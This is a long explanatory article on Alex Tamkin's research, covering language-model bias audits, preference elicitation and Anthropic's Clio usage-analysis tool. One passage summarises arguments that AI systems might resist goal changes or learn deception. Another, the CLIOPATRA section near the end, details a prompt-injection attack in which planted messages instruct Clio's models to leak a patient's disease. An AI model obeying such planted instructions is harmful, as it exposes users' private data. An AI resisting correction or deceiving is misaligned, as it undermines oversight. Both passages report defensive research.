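# Alex Tamkin's research on discrimination by language models and on how people use AI

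## From Stanford to Anthropic: Tamkin's early work and the 2021 report on language models

Alex Tamkin is a machine learning researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and studies how AI systems affect people. Tamkin earned a PhD in computer science at Stanford University under Noah Goodman and had joined Anthropic by October 2023. The speaker biography in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) lists among Tamkin's recent projects the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks the work people use Claude for; Clio, a tool for finding patterns in conversations with Claude; and Claude Artifacts, an interface for working with the model. Nearly all of this research has several authors.

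A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. A model trained only this way continues whatever text it receives, so it may not do what someone asks. Developers therefore add post-training, a further round of training that makes the model follow instructions and stated norms. Researchers can study the resulting model's behavior through a pre-deployment test, in which they give it cases they have devised before its release. They can also study usage data, the records of real conversations between people and the released system. A test can isolate a cause, but it covers only situations that someone anticipated. Usage data also includes unanticipated situations, but any harm in them has already happened by the time researchers study the records.

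### The 2021 workshop report

On 14 October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and other universities met to discuss GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model. It had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor, and could do many new tasks when given a few examples in its input. Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues (2021) summarised the meeting in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*. Tamkin later wrote papers at Anthropic with two of his three co-authors, Jack Clark and Deep Ganguli.

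The participants discussed what large language models can and cannot do, and how their widespread use would affect society. They disagreed about whether GPT-3 understood language. Some said that to understand language, a model must have intentions or respond to requests in the real world. Others argued that such models would always exploit shortcuts, which are correlations in the text that happen to give the right answer. One participant replied that with enough text, a model might come across natural experiments and learn causes from them, much as economists do. A few thought understanding was beside the point because people can do some tasks well without it, as when a man who spoke no French won the French Scrabble championships.

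The participants disagreed about misuse mostly over cost. One doubted that automated disinformation would become a major problem, because photography and Photoshop had raised the same fear and human writers might still be cheaper. Others thought a model would cost far less than training and paying people. Both sides agreed that someone should measure the costs.

GPT-3 showed racial, gender and religious biases, and the participants disagreed less about that than about who should decide what to do. One participant observed that every dataset is biased in some way, so the task is to deal with harmful biases by some legal or moral standard. Some said that companies like OpenAI had no standing to set that standard for society. The participants discussed several remedies, including changes to the training data, human feedback and larger sets of bias tests before release, but considered none of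 them a cure. Human feedback leaves open the question of which humans give it, and a filter can silence the groups it should protect, for instance when they use a slur they have reclaimed.

The participants discussed jobs more briefly. They asked which jobs a model should take over, since work with text ranges from creative writing, which many people enjoy, to content moderation, which often traumatises the people who do it. One participant expected bad results if companies alone made that choice.

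Several participants also warned that OpenAI would soon have competitors. They said developers might have a lead of only six to nine months before others could reproduce their results, and should use that time to set norms.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a related gap for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The workshop's guess was therefore of the right order of magnitude but somewhat too high. The comparison is inexact, because a rival that keeps its weights private might catch up sooner than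 any open-weight model, and the leaders may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make their real lead longer.

The meeting ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what was said but not reveal who said it. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the doubts about disinformation came from a specialist, or how many people in the room shared them. OpenAI staff were also among those discussing the company's product. The report is good evidence of what informed people thought worth arguing about in 2020, but it cannot settle those arguments. Its opinions cannot be attributed to Tamkin. However, one of the research questions listed at its end, whether a model could ask for clarification when unsure, became the subject of his own experiments.

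### The safety section of the foundation models report

Six months later a large group of researchers published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Stanford's survey of models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Tamkin wrote its section on AI safety and alignment with Geoff Keeling, Jack Ryan and Sydney von Arx.

Their argument begins with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward, and which had dominated safety research for a decade. The reward is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, so the system may find a harmful way to maximise it, and an agent with a fixed goal has an incentive to prevent anyone from changing that goal. A foundation model can learn by predicting text and needs no such explicit goal, but the four authors held that goal-directed behaviour could still emerge. People often write with a goal,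 such as persuading a reader, and a model that predicts persuasive text well may acquire a general ability to construct arguments. A robot that learns by imitating videos of people might punch its operator if some of the videos show boxing. Newer training methods that place many agents in one simulated world might also produce deception and strategic planning.

It is also hard to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Nobody can list every use of a general system, and new abilities appear unexpectedly as models grow. Even a single model's abilities depend on small changes to the prompt. GPT-3, for example, became much better at addition when the numbers were written with commas.

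The section then describes two routes to catastrophe. The first is correlated failure. If power grids, weapons and much of the economy all come to rely on adaptations of the same model, one flaw can break several of them at once, including the backups. The second is badly chosen goals, where institutions use capable models to raise simple measures such as profit or GDP and harm the welfare those measures are meant to track. The authors called risks on this scale more speculative than misuse or security flaws, but far greater in magnitude, and thought the models of 2021 might be far from posing them. They asked for better forecasts of what models can do, new alignment methods, and coordination between states, laboratories and businesses. They gave no probabilities, and a joint text from 2021 doesn't show what Tamkin expects now.

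### Finding out what a person wants

Many of the Stanford papers on Tamkin's dblp page are about representation learning, in which a model learns to turn raw data into an internal description that can serve many later tasks. *Language Through a Prism* and a study of transferability (both 2020) examined these descriptions in language models. *Viewmaker Networks*, the DABS benchmark (both 2021) and *Feature Dropout* (2022) dealt with learning them from unlabelled data, and DABS covered many kinds of data.

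Suppose every picture in a training set shows either a red square or a blue circle. A model can sort them perfectly by colour or by shape, and nobody will know which it has learned until a blue square turns up. This problem is called task ambiguity, and it arises when the examples or the instruction fit more than one task. One remedy is active learning, in which the model picks the examples that a person should label next. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) used a simple rule in which the model picks the pictures where it is least confident of its best answer.

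One of their tests used bird photographs that earlier researchers had edited so that 95 per cent of land birds appeared on land and 95 per cent of water birds on water. A model can do well on these by looking only at the background. Under the rule, the model asked for labels on birds in the wrong surroundings far more often than random choice would have, and it needed a fifth as many labels to reach the same accuracy. The paper's headline figure comes from this test, which was the most favourable case. On wildlife photographs, pictures of people and Amazon reviews, random choice needed between 1.3 and 1.8 times as many labels as the rule. When the model started from random parameters instead of pretrained ones, the rule brought no benefit or did harm. Pretrained models represented features such as bird type and background much more separately, which may be why they could pick out the informative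 cases.

In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) studied the problem in language with a test named AmbiBench. Suppose "The researcher is in the museum" is labeled X and "The bear is in the meadow" is labeled Y. "The bear is in the museum" should then be labeled Y if X marks sentences with a human subject, but X if it marks sentences with an indoor location. The two examples fit both readings, so the reader needs a clear instruction or more examples.

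When the instruction named the category, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks. Only OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 came close. Both were large and had been post-trained on human feedback, and models with only one of these traits did poorly. With up to twenty labelled examples, text-davinci-002 did significantly better than the human participants. People and models all fell well short of an ideal reasoner that gets every answer right once the examples have ruled out the rival task. Tamkin and colleagues warned against the word "superhuman", since people, unlike models, get tired and distracted over twenty such sentences.

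They also investigated where the skill came from. OpenAI had not released its post-training data, so they trained the plain version of GPT-3 on a substitute set of 272 ambiguous examples from four of the tasks. The model then matched text-davinci-002 on the two tasks they had held back. Training on similar examples without the ambiguity brought no improvement. That control makes the result persuasive, but only within narrow limits, because the sentences came from templates and allowed exactly two readings, whereas a real request may allow any number.

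In these experiments, the person supplies labels or instructions for the model to interpret. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) instead had the model ask questions in plain language. GPT-4 questioned participants for five minutes about one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what should count as a valid email address. Depending on the group, it invented borderline cases for them to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended ones. Other participants wrote their own instructions for the model, and some in the article task labelled examples. Each of the 388 participants then judged a set of new cases, while GPT-4 estimated from the transcript how likely that person was to say yes. The score was based on the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual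 answer, with more credit for learning quickly.

Questioning did better than self-written instructions in seven of ten comparisons, and people found it no more demanding. Yes-or-no questions did better for all three subjects. The results are modest, because each group had only 20 to 30 people and the advantage over other methods was statistically significant for articles and email addresses but not for the moral question.

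The email task shows why asking might help. Instructions that people had written themselves made the predictions slightly worse than no information did. This may be noise, but the transcripts suggest that people don't have a full description of their preferences ready. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. Asking about concrete cases can bring out preferences that people leave out of a general description. Li and colleagues also saw that a model that questions people well threatens their privacy, because a few facts about someone are sometimes enough to predict many others.

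GPT-4 had no explicit method for choosing its questions. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, with Tamkin as one of two senior authors, supplied one in a system named OPEN. GPT-4 first lists ten features that might matter, for example whether an article discusses science. The system then treats a person's taste as a set of weights θ on those features. If φ(a) and φ(b) are the features of two articles, the probability that the person prefers a to b is σ(θ·φ(a) − θ·φ(b)), where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The system starts with a spread of plausible weights and picks the comparison q with the highest expected information gain:

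EIG(q) = E[H(θ) − H(θ | y, q)]

Here H is entropy, which measures the remaining uncertainty about the weights, and E is the average over the possible answers y. A question scores close to zero if the system can already predict the answer. GPT-4 writes the highest-scoring comparison in ordinary English, the person chooses, and the system updates the weights and repeats the process.

Handa and colleagues tested OPEN on pairs of New York Times articles, with about 40 people in each condition. OPEN's questions led to better predictions than comparisons GPT-4 generated on its own, and OPEN also predicted better than GPT-4 from the same answers. But when GPT-4 made the predictions, its own open-ended questions worked far better than either OPEN's comparisons or its own. Free answers evidently carry more information, but OPEN's statistical model cannot process them, and the team left that problem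 for later work. As the email-address example suggested, participants' own rankings of the features predicted their choices less well than the weights OPEN learned from their answers.

All these numbers are out of date. The leading proprietary model in Raschka's December 2026 comparison is Claude Fable 5.2, and the GPT-3 and GPT-4 experiments are now useful only for their designs and their evidence about people.

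### Asking a public instead of a person

Some participants in the 2020 workshop had said that AI companies should not decide contested questions on society's behalf. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried handing part of the decision to a sample of the public. They built on Constitutional AI, a form of post-training in which a model learns to follow a written list of principles, the constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. Tamkin helped with the framing and advised on design and analysis.

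The team recruited 1,002 American adults, excluding people who had never heard of generative AI. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the survey company's tools did not cover. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. They produced 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and proposals that this kind of training cannot carry out, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

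To choose among the statements, the team used software that grouped voters by opinion, which produced two groups. Each statement's score was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the estimated share of the other. A statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 80 per cent in the other scores 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723, while one with 98 per cent and 30 per cent scores only 0.29. The team then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own. The public model showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing.

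*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) says the experiment points toward a more democratic kind of alignment, but objects that it amounts to majority rule, since the principles that most participants choose govern everyone. The scoring rule partly answers this objection, because a smaller group can block what a larger one wants if its members vote alike often enough for the software to recognise them as a group. But the software recognised only two groups in the whole sample, so a minority of a few per cent had no such protection.

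More fundamentally, Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained on a constitution follows any specific principle in it. The public model was less biased than the one trained on Anthropic's principles, but nobody knew whether it behaved as those 1,002 people had asked.

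## Controlled tests: do language models discriminate when they decide about people?

Economists test employers for discrimination with correspondence audits. They send out applications that are identical except for a trait such as race, which they usually signal with a name, and compare the replies. As Gao, Jiang and Yan report in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), a famous American audit from 2004 found that employers called back applicants with distinctively white names 50 per cent more often than those with distinctively Black names.

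A language model is easier to audit than an employer because researchers can give it the same case hundreds of times, change only who the person is, and measure the probability of each answer. Some participants in the 2020 workshop wanted larger sets of bias tests before a model's release, and in 2023 Tamkin helped build one.

### The 2023 audit of Claude 2.0

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues wanted to cover decisions that people already handed to language models and ones they might hand over in future. They had a language model propose 96 topics, such as approving a loan or awarding a scholarship, and write a short case for each, with blanks for the person's age, race and gender. Each case ended in a yes-or-no question, with "yes" being the answer the person would want. People rated the questions for quality,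 and the team kept 70.

They then filled in the blanks with every combination of nine ages from 20 to 100, three genders and five races. This gave 135 different people and, across the 70 cases, 9,450 prompts. One version of the prompts stated all three traits, while another stated the age but implied race and gender through a name.

To analyse the answers, the team fitted a mixed-effects regression, which estimates the average effect of each trait while allowing for differences between the 70 questions. It compares everyone with a white man aged 60. The discrimination score of a trait is the change it makes to the log odds of a favourable answer:

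score = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

Here p₀ is the probability of "yes" for the 60-year-old white man and p₁ is the probability for the person who differs from him. The same score changes the probability more in a close case than in a clear one. If p₀ is 50 per cent, his log odds are zero, so a score of 1.0 gives p₁ = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73 per cent, and a score of 0.15 gives about 54 per cent. If p₀ is 90 per cent, a score of 1.0 raises p₁ only to about 96 per cent.

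Without any precautions, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people over the baseline man, which the team calls positive discrimination, and disfavoured older people, which it calls negative discrimination. The effects of race were smaller when a name was the only sign of it. This doesn't necessarily show that Claude was fairer in those cases, because it recognised the intended group only weakly from some of the names.

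Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that the test covers little of real life. It varies only three traits and uses paragraph-long descriptions, whereas a real decision might involve a CV, a medical file or a long conversation. It also could not show whether people were giving Claude such decisions, which would require usage data. The team did not endorse using models for the high-stakes decisions in the test, and did not think a good score would justify it. Anthropic's policy memo of the same title adds that the company does not permit its models to make high-risk automated decisions.

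### Problems with the test

Other researchers soon used the dataset. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) applied it to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in English and Dutch, and cites its careful validation, which it says involved 405 human evaluators, as a reason for choosing it. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) found that five of the 70 scenarios broke the dataset's own assumptions, that the wording sometimes changed along with the person's traits, and that the text contained many errors. They rebuilt the dataset with 65 scenarios whose wording stays the same apart from the traits and the grammar that depends on them. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's small Qwen2.5 still favoured Black people, so flaws in the original scenarios are unlikely to fully explain the pattern.

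A deeper objection is that models change their answers when almost anything in a prompt changes. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answers to medical exam questions 14.9 per cent of the time when they swapped the patient's gender, and 14.1 per cent of the time when they only paraphrased a sentence. Without the second figure, the first would look like evidence that the model was sensitive to gender.

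They then reran the 2023 test on two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. For each change of trait, they also paraphrased the baseline case, altering about the same amount of text. On the larger version, the raw scores were similar to Claude 2.0's: +1.00 for Black people, +0.70 for non-binary people and −0.72 for people aged 100. But changing the trait did not affect the answers significantly more than paraphrasing did in any of the 14 comparisons.

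This is a serious result, but it doesn't overturn the original finding. Yang and colleagues note that they tested a different model. Their tests on this dataset also measured how far the answers moved, but not in which direction. A paraphrase that raises some answers and lowers others can move them as far as a trait that mostly raises them, but only the trait would give one group an advantage on average. They did test direction on a task where models guess people's occupations from short biographies, and found clear gender bias. Their work most weakens claims about single decisions, because if the answer for one applicant flips when the race changes, it might have flipped after a paraphrase too.

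### Telling a model not to discriminate

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence or two to the prompt. Tamkin and colleagues tried several additions, including reminders that discrimination is illegal and instructions to ignore the person's traits. The best cut the average discrimination score to about 0.15. A prompt could also lower the score by making the model answer yes for everybody, so the team compared the new decisions with the original ones and found a correlation of about 92 per cent.

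These prompts reduce positive as well as negative discrimination, and people disagree about whether positive discrimination should be corrected. Some see it as a fair response to past injustice, while others see it as another injustice. The team did not try to settle this, and described their methods as a dial that developers and policymakers could set for themselves. That is reasonable for a research paper, but it leaves the choice to whoever deploys the model, and the applicant may never learn what was chosen.

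A 92 per cent correlation is also less reassuring than it seems, because it compares the new answers with the original, biased ones and can stay high even if every answer shifts by the same amount. Christian and Mazor used a stricter standard. They compared the model's answers with those it gives when the case doesn't mention race or gender at all. GPT-4.1's ordinary answers differed from these blind answers by an average of 3.85 on the log-odds scale. Telling it not to discriminate reduced the bias between groups but increased the average difference from the blind answers to 4.85. Asking it to answer as if it didn't know the person's race and gender increased that difference to 9.24, so the model evidently could not reproduce its own blind answers when given that information.

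Christian and Mazor did succeed when they showed each model the decision of a copy of itself that had seen only the redacted case. The models mostly followed that decision, and no group kept a significant advantage. But when the models could choose whether to consult the copy, they often didn't. GPT-4.1 consulted it in 24 per cent of cases when told to ignore race and gender.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether anti-bias prompts still work in more realistic hiring conditions. They used real CVs with altered names and four anti-bias instructions, one of them from the 2023 paper. When the prompt gave little context, the instructions nearly eliminated gaps in interview rates by race and gender, as the earlier work would predict. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of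 its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top tenth of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. These figures are averages over the four instructions, so they don't isolate the effect of the 2023 one.

The gaps were also hard to predict. With Meta's company description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models had to give their reasoning first, and came back when the job became more selective. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the passages about diversity in Meta's description caused the gap, but deleting them made little difference.

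Reading the models' reasoning did not help either. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet reached opposite decisions on 63 CVs depending on the candidate's name and pronouns, and its explanations never mentioned race or gender. It accepted "Tamika Williams" for her 20 years of experience and turned down "Todd Baker", who had the same CV, partly because his experience was mostly in government and the military. An employer who checked these explanations one at a time would find nothing wrong.

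### Changing what happens inside the model

Even when an application is redacted, the remaining details can reveal the applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from CVs and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models they tested favoured candidates from historically Black colleges.

They therefore tried to neutralise race and gender inside the model. As a model reads text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, its activations. Karvonen and Marks ran the cases from the 2023 dataset through a model and averaged the activations for, say, Black and white people. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u that tracks race. They then changed every activation v as the model read a CV:

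v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

The term ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along the race direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The formula moves every candidate to that midpoint and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers did the same for gender. The remaining gaps were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5 points, even for the college affiliations, which the 2023 cases had not included.

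The method lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, depending on the model. In the realistic setting, it also raised the acceptance rate of one model, Google's Gemma-3 12B, from 54 to 67 per cent. Karvonen and Marks interpret such changes mainly as correcting bias, but this increase is larger than the gaps between demographic groups. The method also requires access to a model's activations, so they could test it only on open-weight models. An employer who uses a proprietary model would have to rely on its developer to apply the method.

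Tamkin had worked on this kind of control before, at Stanford. In *Codebook Features* (2023), Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman retrained small language models so that their internal state was the sum of a few codes from a fixed list. They could then make a model write about a topic, such as dragons, by switching on the codes for it.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), which Tamkin wrote with Esin Durmus and others, tried something similar on a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Earlier work at Anthropic had found millions of features in the model, which are directions in its activations that correspond to recognisable concepts. Feature steering adds a multiple of one of these directions to the activations. The team chose 29 features related to bias and politics and tested steering strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5 the model kept most of its general ability, but outside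 that range its accuracy fell steeply. In one example from the study's appendix, a gender feature was set to 12 and the model, which had to complete a sentence about a nurse, rambled about schoolteachers instead.

Even within the safe range, the results were hard to predict. Turning up a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased measured gender bias by 10 per cent and age bias by 13 per cent. A feature for opposition to abortion affected the model's answers about immigration more than a feature about immigrants did. The labels were based on the texts in which each feature was active, and may not describe its effect on the output. Two features, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives, did reduce bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, though the neutrality feature also reduced accuracy somewhat. Instructing the model in a prompt to hold certain views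 on abortion also had a side effect, changing its answers on immigration.

The two studies used different models and tests, so comparing their numbers cannot establish which method is better. The hiring result was probably cleaner partly because Karvonen and Marks derived their directions from the contrasts they wanted to remove, whereas the Anthropic team had to choose from existing features by their labels.

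### Where the preference comes from

Tamkin and colleagues did not know why Claude 2.0 favoured some groups, but they suspected post-training. The people who gave feedback might have had different preferences from the wider public, or the model might have overgeneralised from examples meant to counteract racism and sexism.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, directly tested the effect of post-training. They had 29 models choose between pairs of candidates for 177 occupations, with each candidate's gender, race and disability status stated on the CV. In ten comparisons between a post-trained model and its untuned original, post-training increased the advantage of female candidates by 396 per cent, the advantage of Black candidates by 413 per cent, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152 per cent. The post-trained models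 as a group chose women 13 per cent more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8 per cent more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6 per cent less often than others. By comparison, human employers in earlier audits gave Black applicants 32 per cent fewer positive responses and disabled applicants 41 per cent fewer.

Much of the "amplification" in the title comes from the models' choices becoming less random. The untuned models barely used the candidates' qualifications, so their choices were close to random and left little room for any preference to show. Post-training increased the weight on qualifications by 235 to 352 per cent, to between 3.4 and 4.5 times its old size. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew to about five times their old size, and the disability penalty to 2.5 times. Relative to the weight on qualifications, the gender and race advantages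 therefore grew only modestly, and the disability penalty shrank.

Still, if post-training had only made the choices less random, every weight would have grown by the same factor. Wang and colleagues looked for the reason in the post-training data of Olmo-3, the only models in their sample whose data are fully public. Safety examples that argued for a group's equality were 34 per cent rarer for disability than for gender, and 40 per cent rarer than for race. This fits the idea of overgeneralisation, but the evidence comes from one family of models, and nobody has yet retrained them on a different mix of examples to see whether the preferences change. The comparison also does not test the other guess, that the people giving feedback had unusual preferences.

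Gao and colleagues gave 14 models pairs of applications that differed only in the name, using 24,024 pairs per model for the race comparison. GPT-3.5-turbo, from May 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points and male names by 1.9. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant racial gap. Most later models also favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that newer post-training reversed the old bias.

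But their "before" is a single model. Claude 2.0 also dates from 2023, and it already favoured women and non-white people. One test used names on job applications and the other mostly stated the traits outright, but the simplest explanation for the different results is that companies' models already differed in 2023. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on either race or gender, so post-training doesn't always produce a preference for minorities.

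The preference can also reverse within one model. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), who work at the recruitment company Recruit, kept the candidates the same and varied the job advert. In six small open-weight models, phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" sharply lowered the scores of non-white candidates, and words such as "competitive" lowered those of women. The models were scoring how well a job would suit the candidate, so a low score may partly be a prediction that the candidate would be unwelcome there. A job board that used these scores would still recommend the job to fewer non-white people.

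## Observing real conversations: how Clio works and what it has found

The 2023 audit showed how Claude 2.0 would decide about a loan applicant, but not whether anyone was using it for such decisions. Anthropic released Claude to the public that year. Field (2025) reports in *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* that the company's societal impacts team soon had millions of users and no way to see how they were using Claude. Tamkin, then one of the team's three members, proposed Clio (short for "Claude insights and observations"), built the first version with Deep Ganguli, and led the project.

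Tests before release cover only what testers anticipate, so Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clio* for studying usage data as well. Several things stop AI companies from using or sharing this data. Users tell the models private things, and competitors could learn from anything a company publishes. Reading conversations is repetitive and sometimes distressing, and no human team could keep up with millions of messages a day. Researchers outside the companies have public collections of chats, but these aren't typical. WildChat, whose creators offered free access to OpenAI's models, contains many requests for image-generation prompts, and LMSYS-Chat-1M contains many conversations of people testing what a model could do.

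### From one conversation to a pattern

Suppose Marta, who owns a bakery in a small town, asks Claude in Spanish to write an email to her landlord. She wants another month to pay the rent, and she mentions the landlord's name and the town.

Clio first extracts attributes of each conversation, called facets. Ordinary code counts the turns, and a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, identifies the language and summarizes the request in a sentence, such as "write an email asking a landlord for more time to pay rent". An embedding model then turns this sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists.

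Clio groups the lists with a standard algorithm, k-means. It starts with k centres, assigns each list to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its lists, and repeats. This reduces the total squared distance

Σᵢ ‖eᵢ − c(i)‖²

where eᵢ is the list for conversation i and c(i) is the centre nearest to it. Analysts set k according to the size of the dataset, and it can run to many thousands. Marta's request would probably land among others about rent.

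Tamkin and colleagues found that k-means worked surprisingly well, even though conversations don't fall into naturally separate groups. The boundaries it draws are therefore partly arbitrary, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although about 10 per cent of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. If Marta had also asked about a cake recipe, the results would have left out one of her two requests.

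A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, next reads a sample of the sentences in each cluster and writes a title and a short description, such as "Draft messages to landlords about rent". Claude then sorts the clusters into broader groups, and those into a few dozen top-level categories. An analyst can browse the clusters as a map or a tree and colour them by another facet, such as language, to see which topics are most common in Spanish. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

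Clio has four layers of protection, which should keep the analyst from learning anything about Marta herself. The model that summarises her conversation has instructions to leave out private information. Clio then discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. Willison's (2024) blog post *Clio* gives the goal as at least 1,000 users per cluster. The model that writes the cluster descriptions also has instructions to omit private details, and a final model removes any cluster whose description still contains some. The team counts anything that could identify a village of 100 people or a business of 15 as private, so the name of a very small town should be removed along with the landlord's. Only the size threshold is a fixed rule, since the other three layers depend on a model following its instructions.

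### How accurate the clusters are

To test the whole pipeline, the team had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages, spread over 20 known categories. Clio put 94 per cent of them in the right category, against 5 per cent for random guessing. On a second set about harmful topics, its accuracy was 84 per cent, partly because Claude was evasive when writing and reading such material. In both tests the team gave Clio the correct top-level categories to sort its clusters into, so the scores don't measure how well it creates categories itself.

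Claude wrote the conversations, summarised them and sorted them, so a blind spot at one stage could go unnoticed at the next. The team's manual checks are better evidence of accuracy. Reviewers read 200 real conversations and judged 96 per cent of the summaries accurate. They also checked 5,904 cluster assignments and found that, on average, 3 per cent of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there.

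These checks covered the topics of conversations. Researchers have since used Clio to study how users feel or whether Claude behaved well, and Anthropic warns them not to cite the published accuracy figures for such questions. Claude will find a flaw in every conversation if the question asks for one. It also tends to choose harsh labels, and may call ordinary help with a legal problem "uncredentialed legal advice".

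### Whether the clusters leak private information

Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the clusters that analysts would see. They did not claim a formal guarantee of privacy, which is hard to give for a system that writes free text.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, showed how an attacker might get around the protections. They built a local copy of Clio and ran it on 1,000 WildChat conversations plus an invented medical one. The attacker knows the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the disease. He writes a message that mentions those details, so that k-means will place it next to the patient's conversation. He also includes instructions for Clio's first model to copy the message unchanged and for its second to name the patient's disease in the cluster description. If the minimum cluster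 size is 50, the attacker sends the message 49 times, so that Clio keeps the cluster only if the patient's conversation joins it.

The attack revealed the disease in up to 65 per cent of cases when Alibaba's Qwen models ran the pipeline. With Claude models the figure was 17 per cent, and every disease the attack identified was correct. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the figure for Claude fell from 26 per cent among 1,000 conversations to 2 per cent among 100,000. These runs left out Clio's final audit. Annamalai and colleagues tested it separately and found that it missed major leaks.

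A real attack would be harder than the experiment, which always included the patient's conversation, because a real study draws a random sample from a very large number of conversations. With a threshold of 1,000 users, the attacker would also need to control about that many accounts. Anthropic adds that outsiders don't know a study's questions or sampling dates in advance, and considers the attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers now help design studies, so they or their acquaintances might know enough to plant conversations.

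An audit that Anthropic commissioned from Imperial College London doesn't settle this. With two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, the auditors could not identify any user, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. But they worked from finished clusters and did not try planting anything. The risk to any one user is probably small, but nobody knows its size.

Differential privacy makes it possible to put a number on the risk. It requires that adding or removing one conversation barely changes the probability of any output. If x and x′ are datasets that differ by one conversation, a method M must satisfy

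Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

for every set of outputs E. Smaller values of ε and δ mean more privacy. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a relative of Clio at Google that meets this condition. It adds random noise when it computes the cluster centres and sizes. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a prepared list, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes the description from the most frequent keywords alone. It never sees a conversation or a summary of one, so it has no private details to repeat.

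The privacy guarantee makes Urania's results less detailed. At the loosest setting, Urania recovered 72 per cent of the topics that a simplified version of Clio found in the same data. At the strictest it recovered 8 per cent, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. The guarantee is also weak at the loosest setting, where the values of ε for the three steps add up to 16. The formula therefore allows a probability to change by a factor of e¹⁶, or almost nine million. At the strictest setting the values add up to 4, which still allows a factor of about 55. The guarantee also covers only single conversations, and many people have hundreds.

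Google has nevertheless used the method. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026) describes Urania as its tool for analysing what people ask image models to make. Anthropic has kept Clio's approach and plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

### What people were doing with Claude

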